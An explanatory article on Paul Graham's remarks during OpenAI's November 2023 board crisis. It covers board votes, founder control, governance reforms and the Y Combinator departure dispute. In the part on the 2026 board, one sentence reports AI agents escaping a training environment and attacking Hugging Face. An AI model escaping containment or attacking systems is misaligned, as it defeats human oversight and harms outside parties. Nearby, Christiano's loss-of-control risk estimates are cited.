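# Paul Graham's Public Comments During the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

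## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how was Paul Graham connected to it?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Paul Graham, a programmer, essayist and investor, was one of many people in the technology industry who commented on X during the dispute. He held no position at OpenAI, but he had known Altman for eighteen years. Graham co-founded Y Combinator (YC), the startup accelerator that backed Altman's first company in 2005, and in 2014 he chose Altman to run YC.

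### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations were not enough, and in 2019 OpenAI added a profit-making arm that could take investors' money.

The charity stayed in control through a for-profit company that it owned. That company controlled the operating business, a "capped-profit" company in which investors could earn a return up to a ceiling. Employees and investors, including Microsoft with its minority stake, held interests in the companies below the charity and had no vote on who sat on its board. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. When the crisis began,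 half of the directors were independent, meaning that they did not work for OpenAI, and those directors held no equity in it.

Altman held no equity either. Fortune (2023) called this unusual for a technology founder and gave it as the reason he lacked the kind of control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. That explanation is incomplete, because ordinary shares in the subsidiary carried no votes on the nonprofit board. Even with shares, Altman would have needed directors who sided with him to keep his job.

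In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Three were founders of the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more members had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was now four votes, so the independent directors needed one founder to join them, and Sutskever did.

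(The structure has changed since. Bret Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a recapitalisation in October 2025 that left the charity in control and gave it a stake in the business worth about $130 billion.)

### The five days

- Friday 17 November: around noon in California the board told Altman on a video call that he was out, and it made the news public within the hour. In its statement, OpenAI (2023) gave the reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement contained no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO. The board also took the chairmanship from Brockman but expected him to stay on as an employee; he quit that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* recorded. Three senior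 researchers followed him.
- Saturday 18 November: investors pressed for Altman's return. According to press reports the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him back, then let the deadline pass.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Altman's side wanted a new board and a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. The talks failed, and the board appointed a second interim CEO, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees said they would leave.
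- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. It had about 500 signatures in the first reports that morning and eventually 745, out of roughly 770 employees. One of the signatories was Sutskever, who also wrote on X that he regretted his part in the board's actions.
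- Tuesday 21 November: late in the evening in California, and already Wednesday the 22nd on the east coast, OpenAI announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to survive from the old one. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

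Both interim chief executives were sympathetic to Altman. Murati advocated his reinstatement while she held his job, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. When Altman returned, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

The letter settled the matter in practice, because the board would have had little left to govern if the staff quit. But its 745 signatures are much better evidence of what the staff wanted than of whether the board was right. The directors had published no details of their complaint, so most signatories had little basis for judging whether it was true. Many also had a financial stake in the outcome, because the crisis had put at risk a planned share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI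 at $86 billion. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The support may still have been sincere, since a year of ChatGPT's success had made Altman, as O'Brien (2023) put it for the Associated Press, a sought-after figure across Silicon Valley.

### Graham and the people involved

In 1995 Graham and Robert Morris started Viaweb, a service for building online shops that later became Yahoo Store. He wrote two books on the programming language Lisp and a collection of essays, *Hackers & Painters*. In 2005 he founded YC with Morris, Trevor Blackwell and Jessica Livingston, whom he later married. YC funds startups in groups called batches. Each company gets a small investment and a few months of advice in exchange for a small share of the business, then pitches outside investors at Demo Day. Airbnb, Dropbox, Reddit and Stripe all went through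 YC.

That record is one reason founders listen to him. Another is the essays on his website, which mostly give practical advice and take the founder's side. In *A Fundraising Survival Guide*, for instance, Graham (2008) told founders to assume that investors would always let them down, and counted YC itself among the investors who are "by ordinary standards incompetent". His word on Altman in particular still counts for a lot. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a post on John Gruber's technology blog Daring Fireball, said that a clear statement from Graham that Altman is honest "would carry tremendous weight".

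OpenAI's board replaced Altman with Shear, and both men were among the first founders Graham ever backed. They were in YC's first batch, in the summer of 2005, when it funded only eight startups. Altman's company was Loopt, a location-sharing app. When Graham stepped back from running YC in 2014, he named Altman president. Altman held that post until 2019, and for several of those years he also worked on OpenAI. The terms on which he left YC are disputed.

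The two organisations were close from the start. Altman was running YC when he became co-chair of OpenAI, alongside Elon Musk. Blackwell, one of YC's four founders, was on OpenAI's founding technical team, and Brockman had come from Stripe. The donors listed in the founding announcement included Livingston and YC Research, a non-profit offshoot of the accelerator, but not Graham.

Unlike most people posting that weekend, Graham had known Altman for years. But he knew him as a founder and as YC's president. Graham had not sat on OpenAI's board, and the board's complaint was about what Altman had told its members.

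### Money

Livingston's support in 2015 was a gift to a charity, so it bought her no shares. The announcement did not include the amount of her gift. It put the donors' combined pledges at $1 billion, but that total was for money promised rather than paid. Musk testified in 2026 that he had given roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

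YC, however, does own part of OpenAI. The best evidence is Altman's testimony in the same trial, which was over Musk's suit against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reported that under questioning in May 2026, Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC but maintained that he has no direct stake. Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer suggested Altman had therefore misled the US Senate in 2023, when he testified that he had no equity in OpenAI.

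YC has held its stake in OpenAI since at least the time of the crisis. In a follow-up post, Gruber (2026) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had written in December 2023 that YC owned a stake in OpenAI and that Altman owned a stake in YC. The size of YC's stake is much less certain. Gruber put it at about 0.6%, based on a single unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth a little over $5 billion. If YC held the same fraction in November 2023, it would have been worth about $500 million at the price in the planned share sale.

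How much Graham and Livingston personally stood to gain is not established. Gruber wrote that Graham "has billions of dollars at stake", but he inferred this from the 0.6% and the fact that the couple are two of YC's four founding partners. He cited nothing on how YC divides its holdings or how much of YC either of them still owns. Founding partners would probably share in a gain that large, but the amount could be anywhere from modest to enormous. Gruber's complaint that quotations from Graham about Altman should come with a disclosure holds up even if the amount is not in the billions.

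### What Graham had already written about Altman

Money cannot explain where Graham's good opinion of Altman came from, because he had put it in print seven years before OpenAI existed.

The best-known passage is in the 2008 essay on fundraising, under the heading "Be independent". Graham argues there that investors prefer startups that would survive without them. A young company usually shows this by becoming "ramen profitable", earning just enough to cover the founders' living costs. Graham wrote that Altman was an exception because he could convey the same thing by force of personality. He said you could "parachute him into an island full of cannibals", return in five years, and find that he was king. Graham added that Altman had raised money for Loopt even though it wasn't profitable at the time. Graham said he lacked Altman's deal-making ability.

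In context this is a compliment. Graham and his partners looked for founders who were tough, adaptable and determined, and Altman was his example of one. But Graham was praising Altman's ability to get his way in hostile surroundings. He did not address in the essay whether the people Altman ruled would be better off, or whether Altman was truthful.

Graham (2014) went further in his announcement, *Sam Altman for President*, calling Altman "one of the smartest people I know" and the person he went to for a second opinion on hard problems. He had begun trying to recruit Altman in 2012 and succeeded more than a year later. He said he was making the change because YC had to grow and he was not the best person to grow it. He and Livingston both thought Altman was the best person for this out of everyone they had met in nine years. He also described Altman as one of the rare people who are "fearsomely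 effective and yet fundamentally benevolent", and said that few people realise how much benevolence matters in early-stage investing.

Graham's praise should be discounted somewhat, because people don't usually list their reservations when they introduce a successor they have chosen. But handing over YC was stronger evidence of his trust than the praise was. After watching Altman for nine years, Graham gave him charge of the institution he had built, and the judgement he published that day covered Altman's intentions as well as his talent.

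## What did Graham say during the crisis, and what was his argument?

Graham wrote on X that he asks established startups whether the founders still have board control, meaning enough board votes that nobody can outvote them. He is more optimistic about a company when they do. Readers connected the remark with Altman's dismissal, and it circulated in a collection of reactions to the event, but Graham did not mention OpenAI, Altman or the directors. The remark's exact date is uncertain.

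How much we can infer from the remark depends on when Graham posted it. If he posted it that weekend, readers were right to take it as a comment on OpenAI, because the board had just voted to remove the company's chief executive. If he posted it earlier, it was a general rule of thumb that someone thought fit the crisis. The first seems more likely, since people who collect reactions mostly collect new posts.

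Even then, Graham criticized the board indirectly at most. His optimism was a forecast about how a company would do, and someone could believe that a board had damaged a company's prospects but had good grounds for acting. Graham did not address whether Altman had misled anyone.

There is no record of Graham directly criticizing the directors during those days, or commenting on Shear's appointment, the staff letter or the deal that brought Altman back. This is only weak evidence that he kept quiet, because old posts on X are hard to trace unless somebody quoted them at the time.

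The day after the firing, Fortune quoted the 2014 announcement, including Graham's line that Altman "understands startups better than perhaps anyone I know, including myself". A hurried reader could easily have mistaken this for a response to the news. Graham may well have still believed it, but he wrote it nine years earlier, before OpenAI existed.

Graham's remark about board control does not mention AI safety, and he could have written the same thing about a company in any industry. The directors had not given safety as their reason either, so the omission does not show that he dismissed the subject. He had written enthusiastically about AI earlier that year. Fortune's *Paul Graham calls AI the exact opposite of a solution in search of a problem* (2023) reported that he described it in those words in August 2023. He had noticed that many founders in the YC batch at the time were experts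 in some other field and were using AI on problems their fields had long known about but could not quite solve.

He had also discussed regulation. "The challenges of regulating AI" was one of many topics listed for his 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Supporters and opponents of regulation both think it is challenging, so the topic alone doesn't show that Graham wanted AI either slowed down or built as fast as possible.

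### The case for founders keeping control

Graham had explained why he cares about board control in a December 2010 essay, *Founder Control*. A founder had asked him how often founders keep a majority of the board after a series A, which is usually a startup's first large investment from venture capital firms. The venture capitalists had told this founder that it almost never happened. Traditionally, the board after a series A had two founders, two investors and one independent member. A newer version had one of each, and founders lost their majority under both. Graham emailed the founders YC had funded and learned of a dozen companies where the founders had kept a majority. He predicted that this would soon be normal.

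He thought founders with a board majority still face limits. Investors usually have a veto over certain big decisions, such as selling the company, and the directors still have to act in the shareholders' interest. Boards rarely split when they vote, because they settle most things in discussion beforehand. A majority still matters because the side that knows it would lose a vote tends to press its case less hard in that discussion. Investors who face a founder majority can therefore still persuade the founders, but can no longer compel them.

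Graham gave two reasons why investors should not mind being unable to fire founders. Venture capital firms make most of their money from a few huge successes, and those are rarely the companies where investors need that power. And investors who know they don't have it will have to choose founders they trust, which in his view they should have been doing all along.

The argument is a good one for the investors he had in mind, but it supports his 2023 rule of thumb less directly than it seems to. Graham noted in the essay that the startups able to keep control tend to be the best ones. A founder who still has a majority after several rounds of investment has probably had investors competing to get in. So "do the founders still have board control?" would be a useful question even if control did nothing for a company, because the answer partly reflects how strong the company already was. That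 doesn't mean a struggling startup would improve if its founders had more votes.

His point about trust also assumes that investors can judge a founder correctly at the start and that the judgement will stay right. A venture capital firm can tolerate being wrong about one founder, because it loses only what it invested in that company and has dozens of others.

### From the boardroom to the rest of the company

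In September 2024 Graham applied a similar idea to management in his essay *Founder Mode*, which drew on a talk that Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky had given at a YC event. As Airbnb grew, people had advised Chesky to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs. He followed this advice, with bad results, and then did better by studying how Steve Jobs had run Apple.

Graham called the conventional approach "manager mode", in which the chief executive tells each department head what to achieve and leaves the details to them. In "founder mode", the chief executive works directly with people below the department heads. Graham's example was the annual retreat that Jobs held for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, who were not the 100 highest on the organisation chart. Graham admitted that nobody had yet worked out exactly what founder mode consists of.

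Both essays depend on the belief that founders can do things for their companies that hired managers can't. In the 2010 essay, investors keep the power to convince founders. The 2024 essay goes further by giving founders reasons to distrust the people who would be trying to convince them. Graham wrote that investors who have never been founders don't know how founders should run companies, and that senior executives as a class "include some of the most skillful liars in the world". In a note he put the point about executives more diplomatically, saying that experienced ones are often very good at managing up.

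OpenAI's directors had made a similar complaint in 2023, but about the chief executive, who reported to them. Graham wrote *Founder Mode* for founders, and it has no advice for a board that thinks a founder is managing it.

Critics objected that Graham had generalised from successful founders. The founders who recognised their own experience in Chesky's talk were at the event because their companies had done well. Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also kept tight personal control of their companies, and juries convicted both of fraud.

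The best reply is that neither a list of disasters nor a list of successes settles the question. Companies run by professional managers fail too, and only a comparison of the rates, which Graham did not offer, would show which approach is better. He also predicted that people would abuse the idea, and that founders who can't delegate would use it as an excuse. Besides, a firm like YC can accept many failures because one Airbnb pays for them, so advice that makes an enormous success more likely can be worth following even if it makes the failures worse. This last reply works for the investor's returns, but not for people harmed by a failure, such as FTX's customers.

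### What founder control would have meant at OpenAI

Graham's argument fits OpenAI awkwardly. *Founder Control* is about founders and investors competing for board seats, but OpenAI's investors had no seats and spent the weekend trying to get the founder back.

His question about whether the founders had board control also has no simple answer. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held half the seats, so they could have blocked any removal by voting together, but they could not have passed anything on their own. Graham described one side giving way because it would lose a vote, but with the board split evenly, neither side would have lost one. Sutskever's vote ended the even split, and because there was no meeting, Altman never got the discussion in which, according to Graham, boards really decide things.

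A founder majority on the board would not have saved Altman. If the board had had a seventh member, another founder who was loyal to him, founders would have outnumbered independent directors four to three. Removing Altman would still have taken four votes, and the three independent directors and Sutskever would still have provided them. Altman needed directors who would side with him personally, and Sutskever did not, even though he was a founder.

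Founders of ordinary companies can get that kind of security from shares with extra votes, because shareholders elect the directors. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) pointed out on the day of the dismissal that Zuckerberg has it at Meta, as do Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google. OpenAI's charity had no shareholders, and its directors chose new directors themselves, so the way to control it was to control appointments.

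The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought Altman had been close to doing that. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted on his blog, Gwern argued that Altman had used a page in a little-read paper as a pretext for trying to expel Toner. Expelling her would have given him "a temporary majority", which he could have used to appoint her replacement and then more directors, until his majority was permanent. Gwern added that the board had been unable to agree on new members because everybody on it could count the votes.

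The arithmetic mostly supports Gwern. The table assumes that Brockman and any new appointees vote with Altman, and Sutskever and the remaining independent directors vote against him.

| Board | Votes needed to remove Altman | Votes against him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six directors of November 2023 | 4 | 4 | He goes |
| Seven: the same six and a fourth founder loyal to Altman | 4 | 4 | He goes |
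| Five: Toner expelled and not replaced | 3 | 3 | He goes |
| Six: an ally of Altman in Toner's place | 4 | 3 | He stays |
| Seven: an ally in Toner's place and one more ally | 4 | 3 | He stays, and his side has a majority |

Expelling Toner would not have been enough to protect Altman, because Sutskever could still have joined D'Angelo and McCauley to remove him. Appointing one ally to the board would have prevented that, and after appointing a second, Altman would no longer have needed Sutskever's support. But he would have needed Sutskever's help to reach that point, as well as the vote of D'Angelo or McCauley to expel Toner. It is uncertain whether Altman was following such a plan, because Gwern was not on the board and inferred the motive from what Altman stood to gain.

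Founder control would have kept Altman in his job only if the board could not overrule him, but the board existed to do that when necessary. Graham's alternative to the power to compel a founder is to pick a trustworthy one at the outset. But by November 2023 a majority of the directors had decided that they could not rely on what Altman told them. An investor who reaches that conclusion about a founder can write off the stake and concentrate on other companies. The charity had only one company, and its directors had a duty to everyone the company's technology might affect.

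Still, the five days are fairly good evidence that Graham's rule works as a forecast. Anyone who had asked his question about OpenAI on 16 November would have learned of a real danger to the business, which was that the board had the power to compel the chief executive. Within three days of the board using that power, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Most of the directors responsible then lost their seats.

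It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have been better off without such a board. Some of the damage came from how the directors removed Altman. They had the votes, but to make the decision last they also had to convince the staff and Microsoft, and they published no evidence that might have convinced them.

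## How did his remarks compare with the tech industry's reaction and the dispute over OpenAI's governance?

Most of the prominent people who posted about the dismissal sided with Altman, but their reasons varied, and Graham's was among the less common.

Many in the industry admired Altman. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called him "a hero of mine" on the Friday Altman lost his job, and credited him with building a company worth $90 billion from nothing. By the next day, Brian Chesky of Airbnb had called Altman one of the best founders of his generation and said he fully supported Altman and Brockman. These tributes are evidence of Altman's reputation among executives, but they have little bearing on the complaint against him.

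Others objected to the kind of people who had removed Altman. By Monday 20 November, Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, and Brett Adcock, founder of the robot maker Figure, had both complained that directors with no equity could destroy a valuable company. On Sunday the 19th, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quoted a proposal by the venture capitalist David Sacks. He wanted Altman reinstated, the directors replaced by "founders and investors who have skin in the game", the nonprofit turned into an ordinary corporation, and Musk given shares in return for his early donations. OpenAI's independent directors did have no shares to lose if the company collapsed, but OpenAI had arranged this on purpose, because someone who profits from releasing a product is a poor judge of whether to hold it back.

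A louder group, including the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, blamed doomers. On Saturday the 18th the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for "effective accelerationism", the belief that people should push technology and markets forward as fast as possible. According to Lichtenberg, Andreessen also reposted a thread in which a company founder told "doomer people" that they had used up their one shot. A pseudonymous accelerationist replied that companies should keep effective altruists off their boards. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI. Later accounts weakened the theory that doomers were to blame, though it fitted some early press reports. Shear wrote when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement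 about safety, and the law firm that OpenAI later hired to investigate agreed.

Gary Marcus, the philosopher Toby Ord and the journalist Eric Newcomer defended the board that weekend, asking people to give the directors the benefit of the doubt or to read OpenAI's charter before condemning them. OpenAI had declared in the 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anyone who had read it would have known that the board might one day act against the investors' interests, though not whether this was a good occasion to do so.

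Graham's remark about board control is closest to the complaint about equity, since both concern who should be able to overrule a founder. But Sacks wanted investors on the board, while Graham's rule favours companies where investors can't outvote the founders. Owning shares might have made OpenAI's independent directors more cautious, but it would not have given the founders a majority. Graham did not blame doomers in the remark. He had published his own tributes to Altman years earlier.

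People close to Graham reacted in different ways. Trevor Blackwell, who co-founded YC with him, welcomed Shear as interim CEO. Shear had argued earlier that year for slowing AI development, so Andreessen's side would probably have counted him among the doomers. But Blackwell had known Shear since YC's first batch, and could have considered him a good choice without believing the board was right to fire Altman.

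### The case for and against the board

The best argument for the board is that it couldn't supervise a chief executive whose word it didn't trust, even if it agreed with every one of his decisions. OpenAI's independent directors worked part-time and relied on its executives for most of what they knew about the company. An ordinary board can at least look at sales and profits, but OpenAI's directors had no comparable measure of whether the company was benefiting humanity. If they could not dismiss Altman for losing their trust, it seems they had little real control of the company.

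Critics could accept all of that and still object to how this board had behaved. Four people had put the company at risk without explaining themselves or preparing anyone for what would follow. They had no shareholders to answer to, and the main outside check on them was the state attorneys general, who supervise charities but seldom act within days.

The two arguments conflict over the directors' secrecy. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. This is believable given how hard he fought afterwards. It explains the lack of warning, but not why, for four days after Altman knew, the directors still gave the public no example of what he had done. Legal caution may partly explain their silence.

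### Why the votes were not enough

The directors could appoint a new chief executive but could not make employees work for that person. California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers were free to leave together.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and then to match the pay of anyone who followed them from OpenAI. It had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and held a licence to much of the technology. It was in effect offering to carry on OpenAI's work under a different owner.

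The planned share sale gave employees a reason to want the dispute over quickly, because the buyers were unlikely to pay the agreed price for a company whose staff were about to leave. Even a researcher with no opinion of Altman stood to lose money if it dragged on, and bringing him back was the fastest way to end it.

The directors could still have refused to give in. The staff alleged in their letter that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Luckey and Adcock feared this, but it is a defensible reading of the charter, because a charity with a duty to humanity should not preserve a company that it believes is doing harm. However, closing OpenAI would have served the mission only if it had halted the work, and much the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, with no charity in charge.

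Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Threatening to resign was easier than resigning, and some of them would have given up valuable OpenAI shares by leaving. But the directors could find out only by letting the deadline pass, and by Monday even Sutskever had changed sides.

### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation that Altman had agreed to. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that the two had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI released a summary of their findings but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the report itself.

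Both sides could find support in the summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. But WilmerHale also found that they had rushed the decision without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

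WilmerHale's most quoted finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether the board had good reason to fire him, since a board can have good reason to do something it is not obliged to do. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, went too far in taking the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him. Gerut also pointed out that the summary contains no explanation of what caused the loss of trust, so readers got a conclusion about the procedure but almost no information for judging the complaint. Although WilmerHale is an outside firm, it reported to two directors whose appointments were part of the settlement with Altman.

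On the same day, OpenAI gave Altman back his board seat, a step towards founder control. It also elected three new directors from outside the company: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which were steps towards independent oversight. The hotline addressed a weakness of 2023, when directors depended heavily on what executives chose to tell them.

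### The 2025 conversion

The crisis also started OpenAI's effort to change its legal structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first proposal would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This was close to what Sacks had asked for. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent more than a year on the plan, and the version they accepted in October 2025 was very different from the first proposal.

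OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Stokel-Walker (2026) described the terms in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The foundation holds 26% of the shares, but it controls the company through its power to appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any restriction of its governance rights.

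These terms favour independent oversight, at least on paper. Investors got a simpler company with ordinary shares, but not control of the board. The founders got no votes that would protect Altman from dismissal.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of November 2023 support his argument more than they weaken it, because the nonprofit removed the chief executive but had to take him back within five days.

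### The board in 2026

By October 2026 the foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Campaigners criticised the overlap in *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment they published a year after the settlement. Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

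Some directors also have other interests. *OpenAI Report Card* used documents from Musk's lawsuit to describe a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all personally held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Neither fact shows that anyone made a bad decision. But the 2023 directors based much of their claim to independence on having no money at stake, and the current board would find that claim harder to make.

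In December 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Much of that wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so if the foundation stops a profitable model, it reduces the value of its endowment and the money available for its charitable work.

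The two directors who sit only on the foundation's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reported that he was on both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

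Christiano's views would have alarmed the people who were blaming doomers in 2023. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

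The campaigners called the appointment the bare minimum. The settlement required a second foundation-only director within a year, and OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early, during an uproar over AI agents that had escaped from a training environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. The deadline explains why the foundation added a director, but not why it chose one of the best-known people warning about AI when it could have picked someone it was far more comfortable with.

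Under OpenAI's own rules, as Stokel-Walker described them, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Christiano's committee can overrule that decision, but only if it notices the problem and is willing to act.

If this board tried to dismiss Altman, it would still have to win over the employees, who can still leave. It has more members and more experience of large companies than the old board, and attorneys general now have written commitments to enforce. But most of the changes since 2023 are legal, and the old board already had the legal power it needed. Microsoft has given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until OpenAI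 reaches verified artificial general intelligence if that comes sooner.

Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, divides power differently. When it went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three of its seven directors. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint the other four. So the answer to Graham's question about board control would also be no at Anthropic, although the founders helped choose the first trustees.

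Altman now speaks well of limits on a leader's power. In September 2026 he told Fortune that running YC had taught him that "at best you can govern", because YC owned only a small part of each startup and could not give its founders orders. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reported that he also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure". He argued that OpenAI might need to slow down for humanity's sake, and that he would then be willing to tell investors the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now". He said the choice would not be hard. In that example Altman makes the decision and the structure protects it from the investors, whereas in 2023 the directors used the same structure to overrule him.

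## Was Altman fired from Y Combinator, and does later evidence support Graham's confidence in him?

On 22 November 2023, as news spread that Altman was returning to OpenAI, the Washington Post reported that he had also lost his previous job, at Y Combinator. It said that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco in 2019 "to give his protégé the boot". LittleSis, an online database of ties between powerful people, quotes the sentence in its entry on the two men. If the Post was right, Graham had once fired Altman himself, much as OpenAI's directors had just done.

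The Post relied on three unnamed people "familiar with the incident", a description that could fit someone who was in the room or someone who heard the story at YC a month later. They complained that Altman put his own interests first. Futurism's *It Is Happening Again* quoted one insider as saying that Altman's school of management was "all about prioritizing what's in it for me".

Graham's first known answer came nearly five weeks later, in a Wall Street Journal article on 26 December. He said "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'", because Altman had agreed immediately. That is a poor reason, since someone who resigns as soon as the boss asks has still lost the job because the boss wanted them to leave. The remark got little attention, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review of what Toner said in 2024.

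### Toner's account and Graham's reply

In December 2023, Toner would say only that the board had dismissed Altman over trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She gave details the following May on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the directors and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She added that the problem was not new, saying that reporting since November 2023 had revealed that YC fired him and that this "was hushed up at the time".

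Toner was citing the press, so her remark is not separate evidence about YC. But OpenAI's directors had a version of the story before the Post did. Shortly before the dismissal, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, in which he claimed that YC had pushed Altman out for "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". One of OpenAI's lawyers asked him about the claim in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's suit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he heard it from Murati, who told him about a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap whether it was true.

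Graham answered Toner on X the same month, writing that Altman had run YC and OpenAI at the same time for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Graham and Livingston ("specifically Jessica") told him that if he was going to work on OpenAI full time, they should find someone else to run YC. Altman agreed. Graham said they would have been equally happy if he had found another chief executive for OpenAI and stayed at YC, and wrote, "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

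Unlike the Post's sources, Graham put his name to his account, and he was describing his own and his wife's actions. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* judged Toner's claim false, arguing that the couple would have had little reason to defend a man they had fired. But they may have had reasons to defend him anyway, since they had chosen him to run YC, Graham had publicly vouched for his benevolence, and YC owned part of OpenAI. These possible motives don't make Graham's account untrue.

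### The New Yorker's version

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman's trustworthiness by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Their account of YC, which Daring Fireball quoted at length, was based on interviews with several of its founders and partners and on documents from the time. They reported that by 2018 several partners were frustrated enough with Altman to complain to Graham. Graham and Livingston then had a frank conversation with Altman, after which Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice.

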